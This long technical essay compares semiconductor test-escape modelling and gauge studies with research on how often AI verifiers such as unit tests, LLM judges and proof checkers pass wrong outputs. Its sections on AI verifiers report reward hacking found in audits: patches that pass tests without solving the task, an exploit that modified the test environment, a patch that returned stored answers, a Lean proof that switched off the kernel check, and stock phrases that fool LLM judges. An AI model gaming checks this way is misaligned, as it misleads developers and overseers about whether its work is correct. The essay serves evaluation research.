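Engineers estimate both parameters from test data. At 50% yield and 99% coverage, strong clustering (κ = 0.5) lowers predicted escapes from about 6,900 to 3,800 DPM.

A second correction deals with several tests on the same chip. Suppose two tests each catch 95% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.25%, which means 263 DPM at a yield of 90%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second test adds nothing and the figure stays at 5,254 DPM. The coverage figures alone don't show which case applies. *Modeling Test Escape Rate as a Function of Multiple Coverages* (Butler, Carulli and Saxena, 2008) describes a method, developed at Texas Instruments, that predicts escapes from the yield and several overlapping coverages. A follow-up, *Multidimensional Test Escape Rate Modeling* (Butler, Carulli and colleagues, 2009), covers chips that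 also contain several types of circuit.

The third correction is for a faulty tester. Many chips contain built-in self-test hardware, which comes from the same production process as the rest of the chip and can have the same defects. Nakamura and colleagues keep the Williams–Brown formula but replace T with an effective coverage:

T′ = T[Y^a + r(1 − Y^a)]

Here a is the area of the test hardware divided by the area of the circuit it tests, so Y^a is the probability that the test hardware works. The ratio r compares coverage when that hardware is faulty with coverage when it works. In the paper's example, the yield is 90%, the test hardware takes up 5% of the chip, and coverage falls from 95% to 40% if that hardware is faulty. Accounting for the chance of faulty test hardware raises escapes only from 5,254 to 5,569 DPM.

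The effect is much larger when production is new and yields are low. With the same test hardware, a yield of 50% and a nominal coverage of 99%, the formula gives about 21,000 DPM instead of 6,900. At this coverage, few faults escape a working tester, so most escapes come from broken testers.

### Escapes in Google's data centres

The fleet figure of about 5,000 DPM quoted earlier, at least ten times what the industry expects, is an estimate based on chip replacements at Google. Google replaces a chip when crashes, failed tests or checks in its software suggest something is wrong. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the replacement of about 0.5% of chips to test escapes. The estimate excludes replacements caused by design bugs and analogue circuit problems, but it is still rough because most replaced chips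 never get a full diagnosis.

Google found that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result with no sign of an error. Across 11 platforms from four generations, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. Newer chips undergo more testing in the factory, but the problem has not materially improved. The true rates could be higher, since Google can count only the chips whose errors its tests expose.

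Mitra and colleagues report how Google found the defective machines for one widely used platform. Each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above it had missed.

| Method | Machines found per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests during idle time or repairs | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other signs of poor system health | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks inside applications | 393 | 10% |

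So 88% of the defective machines were already in service when Google found them.

These figures do not by themselves refute the Williams–Brown formula. It gives 5,000 DPM at 50% yield and 99.3% coverage, which are plausible values for a difficult chip. The fleet estimate also includes chips that failed early in service ("early-life failures"). No factory test could have detected an error that a chip was not yet making, although tests under high voltage and temperature aim to make weak chips fail in the factory.

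Better evidence about the tests comes from chips that Google returned to their makers for analysis. In 28% of cases, the makers found a gap in their tests, and they had closed it in about two-thirds of those. Another 29% were early-life failures, and 7% had been damaged on the way. The makers could not get the remaining 36% to fail. Some of those were probably sound, because when a system with several chips fails, Google may return all of them. Others may fail only under conditions that the makers cannot reproduce. Google returned fewer than 10% of the defective chips and chose the ones that looked most interesting, so these shares may not hold for the rest.

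Mitra and colleagues give several reasons why factory tests miss so many defective chips. They call stuck-at faults a grossly inaccurate description of real defects. Cell-aware models are more realistic, but they require data on the electrical properties of breaks and shorts, which may be hard to get. The software that generates test patterns also tends to consider defects only inside standard cells, although a defect can occur anywhere on the chip.

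A test can also miss a defect because it runs under the wrong conditions. Some chips work at most combinations of voltage, temperature and speed but fail at a few. Manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, and trying every combination would take far longer. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Intel engineers caught more bad chips by lowering the supply voltage by as little as 10 millivolts. In the same article, Google's Sandeep Bhatia describes how ordinary programs make the power supply inside a chip fluctuate, which could trigger a fault that appears only at a particular voltage. A simulator that checks only 0s and 1s would count such a fault as covered if the right signals reached it, whatever the voltage.

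### Defective servers that existing checks missed

Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, tested suspect servers with a different kind of check. Their tool modifies a program so that the processor carries out many of its instructions twice with the same inputs and compares the results. This check would miss a defect that produced the same wrong answer both times. But even a permanent defect can produce different answers, because the result also depends on what the processor has just been doing and on its electrical state. In 24% of the errors that the tool detected on a group of confirmed-defective servers, both answers were wrong and different from each other.

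The researchers tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined, out of a fleet of many millions, and a separate group of 20 servers confirmed to be defective. They compared their checks with cpu-check, an open-source Google test suite that checks only the final results of its programs. They added their own checks to those programs, so both kinds of check ran on the same computations. They also added their checks to ordinary data-centre workloads, which have no built-in way to tell whether the result is right.

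| What detected the server | Servers |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of check in cpu-check | 58 |
| Only the new checks in cpu-check | 31 |
| Only cpu-check's original checks | 6 |
| Only the new checks in ordinary workloads | 11 |

The new checks found 100 defective servers, and the original checks had missed 42 of them. All these servers were already under suspicion, so the study does not show how many defective servers remain in the rest of the fleet.

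Even combined, the tests in this study missed 6 of the 20 confirmed-defective servers, despite more than 2,000 hours of testing per server. All 20 had previously failed at least one test by Google or the chip maker.

Vavelidou and colleagues also tried to reproduce errors by running a failing instruction on its own, with the inputs that had caused the failure. This worked on only one server. Running a short block of code around the instruction reproduced errors on one more. In full programs, most failing instruction types went wrong in only a small fraction of the places where they occurred, often under 1%.

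A useful fault list for this kind of test would therefore have to include every instruction in every possible processor state, and there are far too many of these combinations to count. Vavelidou and colleagues conclude that no known metric accurately measures how much of the hardware such a test covers. As a substitute, an earlier tool called SiliFuzz generates tests that cover as many paths as possible through a software imitation of the processor. Given equal running time, SiliFuzz found 42 defective servers and the modified cpu-check found 71.

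### What a coverage figure leaves out

Fault coverage is the percentage of listed faults that a test detects, so even 100% coverage places no limit on escapes from unlisted faults. Suppose that 1% of chips have a defect that behaves unlike any listed fault, and that the test happens to catch 90% of these chips. The 10% it misses add about 1,000 DPM to the escape rate. Raising T from 99% to 100% would not change this, and the coverage report includes neither the 1% nor the 90% needed to calculate it.

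Tests catch many unlisted defects by luck, because patterns designed for one fault also exercise the circuit around it. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, the signal values required by the fault model could not explain the detection of more than 90% of the defective chips that tests caught. Such luck makes a coverage figure look more meaningful than it is, because the tests often work for reasons the figure does not measure.

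The last few percentage points of fault coverage may also be worth less than the earlier ones. Jennifer Dworak, an electrical engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, points to research showing that test patterns added near the end are increasingly fitted to the fault model rather than to real defects. Once a factory's tests cover 98% of stuck-at faults, patterns for the remaining 2% may do little to catch a loose connection.

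A drop in new detections doesn't prove that a test is comprehensive, either. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips, until further testing found many more.

### Could mutation score play the part of T?

Mutation testing is a close counterpart to fault simulation in software engineering. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. The test suite "kills" a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

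A developer could treat the score as coverage and set β to one minus the score, but only if the suite catches real bugs as often as planted ones. Under that assumption, a suite that kills 95% of mutants would have a β of 5%. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 4.8% of those that pass would be wrong.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs. For each bug, it looked for "coupled" mutants, which are small planted changes such that a test that catches them would also catch the bug. It found coupled mutants for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of planted change, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all.

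Google found a similar result in its own code. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) took 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed and generated nearly 400,000 mutants in the affected lines. They counted a bug as coupled if the tests added with the fix killed a mutant that had survived the earlier tests. They found that 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, were coupled. The earlier tests had already run the code that contained these bugs, so measuring which lines the tests execute would not have revealed the gap.

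They then inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs. For 27 of them, a stronger or additional kind of mutation might have helped. They could think of no suitable mutation for the other 23, because the bug was, for example, in a configuration or in the specification. If the sample is representative, about 14% of all the bugs were of this second kind, close to the 17% that Just and colleagues found. Changing a line of code can show whether the tests would notice a mistake in implementing an algorithm, but not whether the algorithm was the right one.

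These bugs can raise the escape rate substantially. Suppose that a suite catches 95% of the 70% of bugs that mutants represent, but only half of the rest. Its β is then 18.5%, and if half of the programs are correct, about 16% of those that pass are wrong, compared with 4.8% if the suite caught 95% of all bugs. The 50% catch rate is only a guess, and mutation testing can't measure it. The 70% is uncertain too, since both studies used bugs that developers had found and fixed. Bugs that nobody noticed may be less like mutants, and so may a language model's mistakes.

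The mutants are not independent either. Petrović and colleagues found that most mutants on the same line are killed or survive together, so a score may count one gap in the tests many times, depending on how many mutants the tool put there. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

### Does a higher score mean more real bugs caught?

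A mutation score could still be useful for comparing test suites, even if it is a poor estimate of 1−β. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argue that much of the correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection comes from the number of tests, because a larger suite kills more mutants and catches more real bugs. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, so the rest mostly added noise. But suites with the highest scores did catch significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size, so killing mutants still seems a good way to improve a suite.

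*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the correct version of the code, those with higher average mutation scores also caught more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, though from only 13 data points, as two of the models were run both with and without reasoning. It held up fairly well when the researchers fixed the number of tests, but was weak among different sets of suites by the same model. The score can therefore help a developer choose which model should write the tests, but is little help in judging whether one batch of that model's tests is better than another.

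Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from. A tool normally discards any test that fails on the original program, because such a test would appear to kill every mutant. If the original has a bug, the tool discards the tests that expose it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a method wrongly treated two pieces of text with the same content as different. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, but it wrote a test requiring the right answer when it saw the corrected code.

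This restriction matters less for a benchmark or training set that comes with reference solutions, because the developer can plant bugs in those. But the developer can't use the method when a model writes a new program and its tests together and nobody has a correct version.

### Planting mistakes that models make

Several recent projects replace small code changes with mistakes closer to those AI systems make. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) has a language model write plausible but wrong repairs to a buggy program. Some hide the symptom, some fix only part of the problem, and others work only for particular inputs. The "laxity rate" of a new test is the share of these repairs that pass it but fail a trusted human-written test. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses similar planted mistakes to find gaps in a coding benchmark and to write stronger tests for half of the benchmark's tasks.

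Such measures need a safeguard against tests that reject everything. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) removes every test that fails on a correct reference program before it calculates a mutation score. The chip formula of Nakamura and colleagues has the same problem, because it assigns 100% coverage to a broken self-test circuit that fails every chip.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects patches that coding agents wrote for 619 software tasks. It measures the share of wrong patches that a test suite rejects and the share of correct patches that it accepts. These shares estimate 1−β and the sensitivity s directly, without assuming that planted bugs resemble real ones. The estimates apply only to the mistakes in the sample, though, and a new agent may make others.

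## How often do AI verifiers pass wrong outputs?

A mutation score estimates false passes from planted bugs. A more direct method is to collect real outputs from AI systems, get a reference verdict on each one, and count how often the verifier disagrees with it. Researchers have done this for every main kind of verifier. Unit tests and LLM judges tend to pass bad work, and answer checkers tend to reject good work. Proof checkers are almost perfect, but the formal statement they check may be the wrong one. Published rates vary widely, partly because the studies counted different things.

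Test suites have had the most scrutiny, especially those of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a real problem report (an "issue") and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the tests that failed because of the problem now succeed and a set of older tests still succeed. The usual reference is the gold patch, the fix the project's developers wrote.

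### A hole in the tests is not a wrong output

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tasks whose tests can pass a wrong patch. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and had it try to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the gold patch on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. The sample was 49 tasks from two of the 12 projects.

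| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

An earlier version of the audit gave about 28.5% for the first attacker, and Gupta and Joshi quote that figure in their survey. Rajan lowered it after finding that the tests for three of the 14 "hackable" tasks had passed only the correct fix. An attacker trying to write a wrong patch sometimes writes the right one by accident, as Sonnet 5.5 did in 31% of its passing attempts when it could not see the gold patch. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, 2 to 4 of 16 tasks had hackable tests.

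These percentages count tasks, so they are neither false-pass rates nor escape rates. A task is hackable if even one bad patch passes, however rarely a model would write such a patch. As an extreme case, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving anything. The official tests ran in an environment that the patch could modify, so every task was hackable, but that doesn't make an ordinary model's passes wrong.

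Rajan measured both quantities on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark with longer tasks written from scratch. The attacker found a hole in 9 of 112 tasks (8%), which is the more useful figure for someone worried about what a model might learn to exploit in training. Someone reading the leaderboard will get more from the audit, which confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from the five highest-scoring models with public patches were wrong.

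### How many passing patches are wrong?

The early figures were high. In 2023, researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%, according to Gupta and Joshi. A 2024 audit of the original SWE-bench cut one agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97% by removing patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions. Models at the time solved few tasks, so even a modest β would have produced a high escape rate.

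For SWE-bench Verified, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding tools. They did three things:

1. They ran all of each project's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that changed along with the original fix. On average, 7.8% of passing patches failed the full set.
2. They had a language model write tests that would pass on one patch and fail on the other. These showed that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch.
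3. They inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong.

By extrapolation, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by roughly 6 percentage points. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The tool's patch stopped these errors by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so the library also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.

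*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts by newer models on five benchmarks. An AI agent broke each task description into requirements and wrote tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed, and a second agent then checked whether the task description required the tested behaviour. The audit refuted 34.4% of the passes. The table's last column divides the refuted attempts by all bad attempts, assuming that every attempt that failed the official tests was bad.

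| Benchmark | Passed / attempted | Refuted | Escape rate | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 / 1,000 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 / 85 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 / 1,462 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 / 6,236 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 / 79 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have purpose-written tests, and Yao and colleagues infer from their high escape rates that careful design does not remove the problem. The last column suggests that those tests are not much worse than the others. About a quarter of bad attempts pass on each of the five benchmarks, and the escape rate is highest where models fail most often, as in the earlier example of one tester and two sources. The implied β would be higher if the official tests had also rejected some correct work.

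### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passes on DeepSWE, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. They looked at different attempts and mostly different models, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold gap.

The two audits found differences at similar rates, so most of the gap between their results seems to come from deciding which differences count as errors. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 passing patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions stated. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong. A stricter model review then confirmed 12 of the 47, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound.

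There are also reasons to think that 43.5% is too high. Yao and colleagues tried a shortcut that reuses the tests found on one attempt to check other attempts at the same task. It refuted 1,822 passes on DeepSWE, but the full audit agreed with only half, which they attribute mainly to vague task descriptions. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a similar audit of the SWE-Gym training set, two people rechecked 15 patches that models had labelled as false passes. One confirmed 10 and the other 12.

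The true escape rate on DeepSWE is probably between 0.9% and 43.5%, a range too wide to be very useful. Estimates for SWE-bench Verified are closer together, at about 11% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Those two estimates come from different methods and models.

Rajan also checked patches that had already served as training data. All of them had passed their tests, and models again did the reviewing.

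| Training set | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

For SWE-smith, the share was 6.4% if two model reviewers had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough. Some of the wrong patches were incomplete, but one detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers.

All these figures are escape rates. A study can measure β only if it also identifies which rejected outputs were bad, and few studies do. Gupta and Joshi report one example for MBPP, a set of short coding problems. The original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, so the true β was nearer 8%.

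### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

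The maintainers' decisions contained considerable noise. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The automatic score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. If "good" means "works correctly", only the first two are false passes, so these rejections do not amount to a 50% escape rate. The patches came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to review comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

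The same study also provides a small check on how often the tests failed valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many more false fails, but in a sample that was likely to contain them. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that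 the description left out.

Such tests can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning used remembered release notes to fill in a parameter that the task didn't state. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model with correct code may therefore have passed because it saw the answer in training.

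OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Most of the flaws again made correct work fail. Tests that check too little, and so let incomplete work pass, were the main flaw in 4.1% of tasks according to AI investigators and 9.4% according to human engineers.

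Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work, and the repaired tests can still pass wrong patches. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours resolving the problems that an AI audit had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the new version and found a way to pass 23 of them with a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

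Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks. Only 0.6% of attempts fail, so an escape rate of 1% would mean wrong passes outnumber visible failures. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned subset.

### Answer checkers reject too much

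Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, or 1−E, and recall is the sensitivity s. So at most 1% of passes are wrong, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

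High precision does not guarantee a low β. If 90% of answers are correct and s is 0.9, a verifier can have a precision of 0.99 and still have a β of 8%, because there are few wrong answers to pass. One study in the survey found that the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

The false fails come from ordinary differences in language, notation and formatting. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Changing the checker's settings can therefore change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

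False passes do occur. One checker in the same audit accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or larger. This was probably meant to allow for rounding, which makes sense for a measured quantity but not for a count. The reference answer can be wrong too. In one set of supposedly wrong answers that researchers assembled, 16.4% were correct but had been mislabeled because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

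### Proof checkers and the statement problem

A proof checker such as Lean verifies each logical step with a small program called the kernel. When something goes wrong, the fault is usually in the formal statement, as in the problem whose formal version left out the equality cases. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. Some defects make a problem trivial, so bad proofs pass, and others make it impossible to prove. The total isn't an error rate, because one problem can have several defects and many defects may never affect a verdict.

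The risk of passing a wrong answer is greater when a model also writes the formal statement. In one system from the survey, a model translates an answer into a formal claim and then tries to prove it. The system's precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, far more than for a simple answer checker on mathematics.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In a task from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, Rajan's attacker got a bad Lean proof accepted by defining a custom proof command that turned off the kernel's type check. The claim that proof checkers have no false passes assumes that the kernel ran.

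### LLM judges pass too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of lenient judges. Language models wrote feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled every feedback item from six of the models as valid or invalid. The labels for five models took about 200 hours, and those for the sixth came from an earlier study. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same items.

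Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of valid items but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones, so β was above 75%. Only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so overall accuracy hides these misses. Out of 1,000 items, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would pass 888 valid items and 56 invalid ones. It would be right 90.7% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The escape rate would be 6.0%, compared with 7.5% with no judge at all.

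Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, caught 53.5% of invalid items but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones. On the same 1,000 items, it would reduce invalid passes from 56 to 35 but reject 150 valid items. These results cover a single task and models that are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges.

LLM judges can be lenient even in mathematics. On MATH-500, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while the rule-based checker passed no wrong answers. Some judges also pass responses that contain no answer, only a symbol such as a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B passed such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o passed them 14.6% of the time. These responses are attacks, so the rates don't measure how often judges pass wrong answers in normal output.

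*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested models on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and found that they were often less accurate at verifying an answer than at solving the same task. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they tended to miss a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria helped.

That difficulty with near-correct solutions may explain why a judge's β can rise as the judged model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without a reference answer that caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Its false fails depended instead on how hard the problem was. It rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. A β measured on an older model may therefore be too low for a newer, stronger one.

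Not every model-based verifier is lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to score responses, passed only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the wrong responses by corrupting text, and such errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes itself. Turning scores into verdicts also requires a cut-off, so the strictness may come partly from the choice of cut-off, just as a wide guard band makes a test stricter.

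### What decides the direction of the error?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier leans toward false passes or false fails depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model. A checker that accepts only one form of answer rejects correct work in any other form, which is why answer checkers have so many false fails. Wrong work passes when a checker covers only part of what matters, as short test suites do. Fixed rules can have this problem too. In a logic benchmark where models had to work out a general rule, the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Some models listed the labels instead of giving a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

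Many test suites both reject correct patches and pass wrong ones. Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so a suite can require a function name from the developer's fix and reject a correct patch that uses a different name. The same suite can also omit a case that the fix handled easily, so a patch that gets that case wrong can still pass.

Who builds a verifier matters most when the builder is a language model. Models are lenient as judges, but the tests they write are usually too strict. Rajan had a model write tests to block known bad patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct reference patch, because of mistakes such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write complete verifiers without seeing a reference solution, and these also erred mainly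 by rejecting correct work.

A likely reason is that a test specifies an exact expected result, so almost any mistake in it makes correct programs fail, whereas a judge works without a fixed expected result and passes any output in which it finds no fault. In Rajan's audit, a model judge was also asked whether each new test would block the bad patch it targeted. Running the code could settle 61 of its "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 of the 30 cases the test failed the gold patch, and in the other 16 the bad patch still passed.

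## How is the tester itself tested?

Most audits of AI verifiers so far have been one-off research projects. Factories audit their testers routinely, because an instrument's accuracy can drift within months. *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010) sets out the car industry's procedure. The manual is from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), whose working group was backed by Chrysler, Ford and General Motors.

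The procedure separates three properties of a gauge. Repeatability is how closely its readings agree when it measures the same part again. Reproducibility is how closely readings agree across different operators, instruments or conditions. Bias, as in the guard-band model, is the gauge's average error. Engineers can study the first two without knowing any true values, but they need a reference to find bias.

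### A gauge study step by step

In a gauge study, several operators measure the same parts several times each. The parts should cover the normal range of production, and the operators should be the people who normally use the gauge. They measure the parts in random order so that any drift spreads evenly over them. They don't know which part they are measuring, so they can't repeat a reading from memory.

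An automated tester may have no operator, but a factory can compare test stations in the same way. Suppose that two stations each measure the supply current of three circuit boards twice, in milliamps:

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | 50, 50 | 51, 53 |
| Board 2 | 59, 61 | 62, 62 |
| Board 3 | 72, 74 | 74, 76 |

The calculation splits the variance of these readings into three parts:

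1. Repeatability. The variance of a pair of readings is half the square of their difference. Over the six pairs this averages 1.33, which is a standard deviation of 1.15.
2. Reproducibility. Station A averages 61 and station B averages 63, and the variance of those two numbers is 2. Each average covers six readings, so repeat error accounts for 1.33/6 = 0.22 of it. The remaining 1.78 is a standard deviation of 1.33.
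3. Differences between boards. The boards average 51, 61 and 74, with a variance of 133. Repeat error accounts for 1.33/4 = 0.33, and the remaining 132.67 is a standard deviation of 11.52.

The tester's own variance is 1.33 + 1.78 = 3.11, a standard deviation of 1.76. The total variance is 135.78, a standard deviation of 11.65. The tester's standard deviation is therefore 15% of the total (1.76/11.65). Percentages based on standard deviations don't add up to 100%. The tester accounts for only 2.3% of the total variance.

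A gauge study provides the tester's standard deviation, which the guard-band formulas took as given. Separating repeatability from reproducibility can also help locate a problem. Poor repeatability may mean a worn instrument or a loose clamp, while poor reproducibility may mean that operators need training or, in this example, that one station needs adjusting.

Three boards and two stations are far too few for a real study. AIAG works through an example with ten parts, three operators and three readings each, in which the gauge's standard deviation is 27.9% of the total standard deviation. Even this figure is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the gauge's standard deviation runs from 0.24 to 1.03, mostly because three operators are too few to show how much operators in general differ. If the part standard deviation is 1.04, as estimated, the gauge's percentage could be anywhere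 from 22% to 70%.

### What percentage is acceptable?

AIAG generally considers a gauge acceptable if it accounts for under 10% of the variation and unacceptable if it accounts for over 30%. Between those limits, the decision depends on how important the measurement is and on the cost of things such as the gauge and repairs. *Is my measurement system acceptable?*, a guide from the statistical software maker Minitab, gives the same limits and converts them to 1% and 9% of the variance.

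Another rule is that the gauge should be able to sort production into at least five distinct categories. The number of categories is 1.41 times the ratio of the part standard deviation to the gauge standard deviation, rounded down. It is 9 for the boards and only 4 in AIAG's ten-part example, though the sample report still describes that gauge as acceptable for process control.

These limits are conventions. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* finds no apparent rationale for 10% and 30%. A competing scheme by the statistician Donald Wheeler, which Minitab also describes, allows up to about 45% for a gauge in its top class, because such a gauge can still detect a large shift in the production average.

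AIAG warns against using the percentages as the only test, partly because a supplier can get a low figure by choosing parts that vary more than normal production. Parts that vary less raise the figure. If the boards' true currents had a standard deviation of 3 milliamps instead of 11.5, the same two stations would consume 51% of the variation. The percentage depends on both the tester and the parts, but it can be mistaken for a measure of the tester alone, and the same confusion occurs in studies of LLM judges.

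### Gauges that only pass or fail

Many testers give only a verdict, so engineers have no readings whose variance they can split. For these testers, AIAG describes an attribute study. In its example, a part must measure between 0.45 and 0.55. Three appraisers have 50 parts, and each check every part three times with a pass/fail gauge. Reference verdicts from a more accurate instrument classify 34 parts as good and 16 as bad. When no instrument can measure the property, experts decide in advance which samples are good.

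The study first measures how well the appraisers agree with each other. Appraisers A and B gave the same verdict in 141 of 150 comparisons, or 94%. That sounds impressive, but each of them passed about two-thirds of the parts, so they would have agreed 56% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.75 are good to excellent and values below 0.40 are poor.

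The comparison with the reference gives the error rates:

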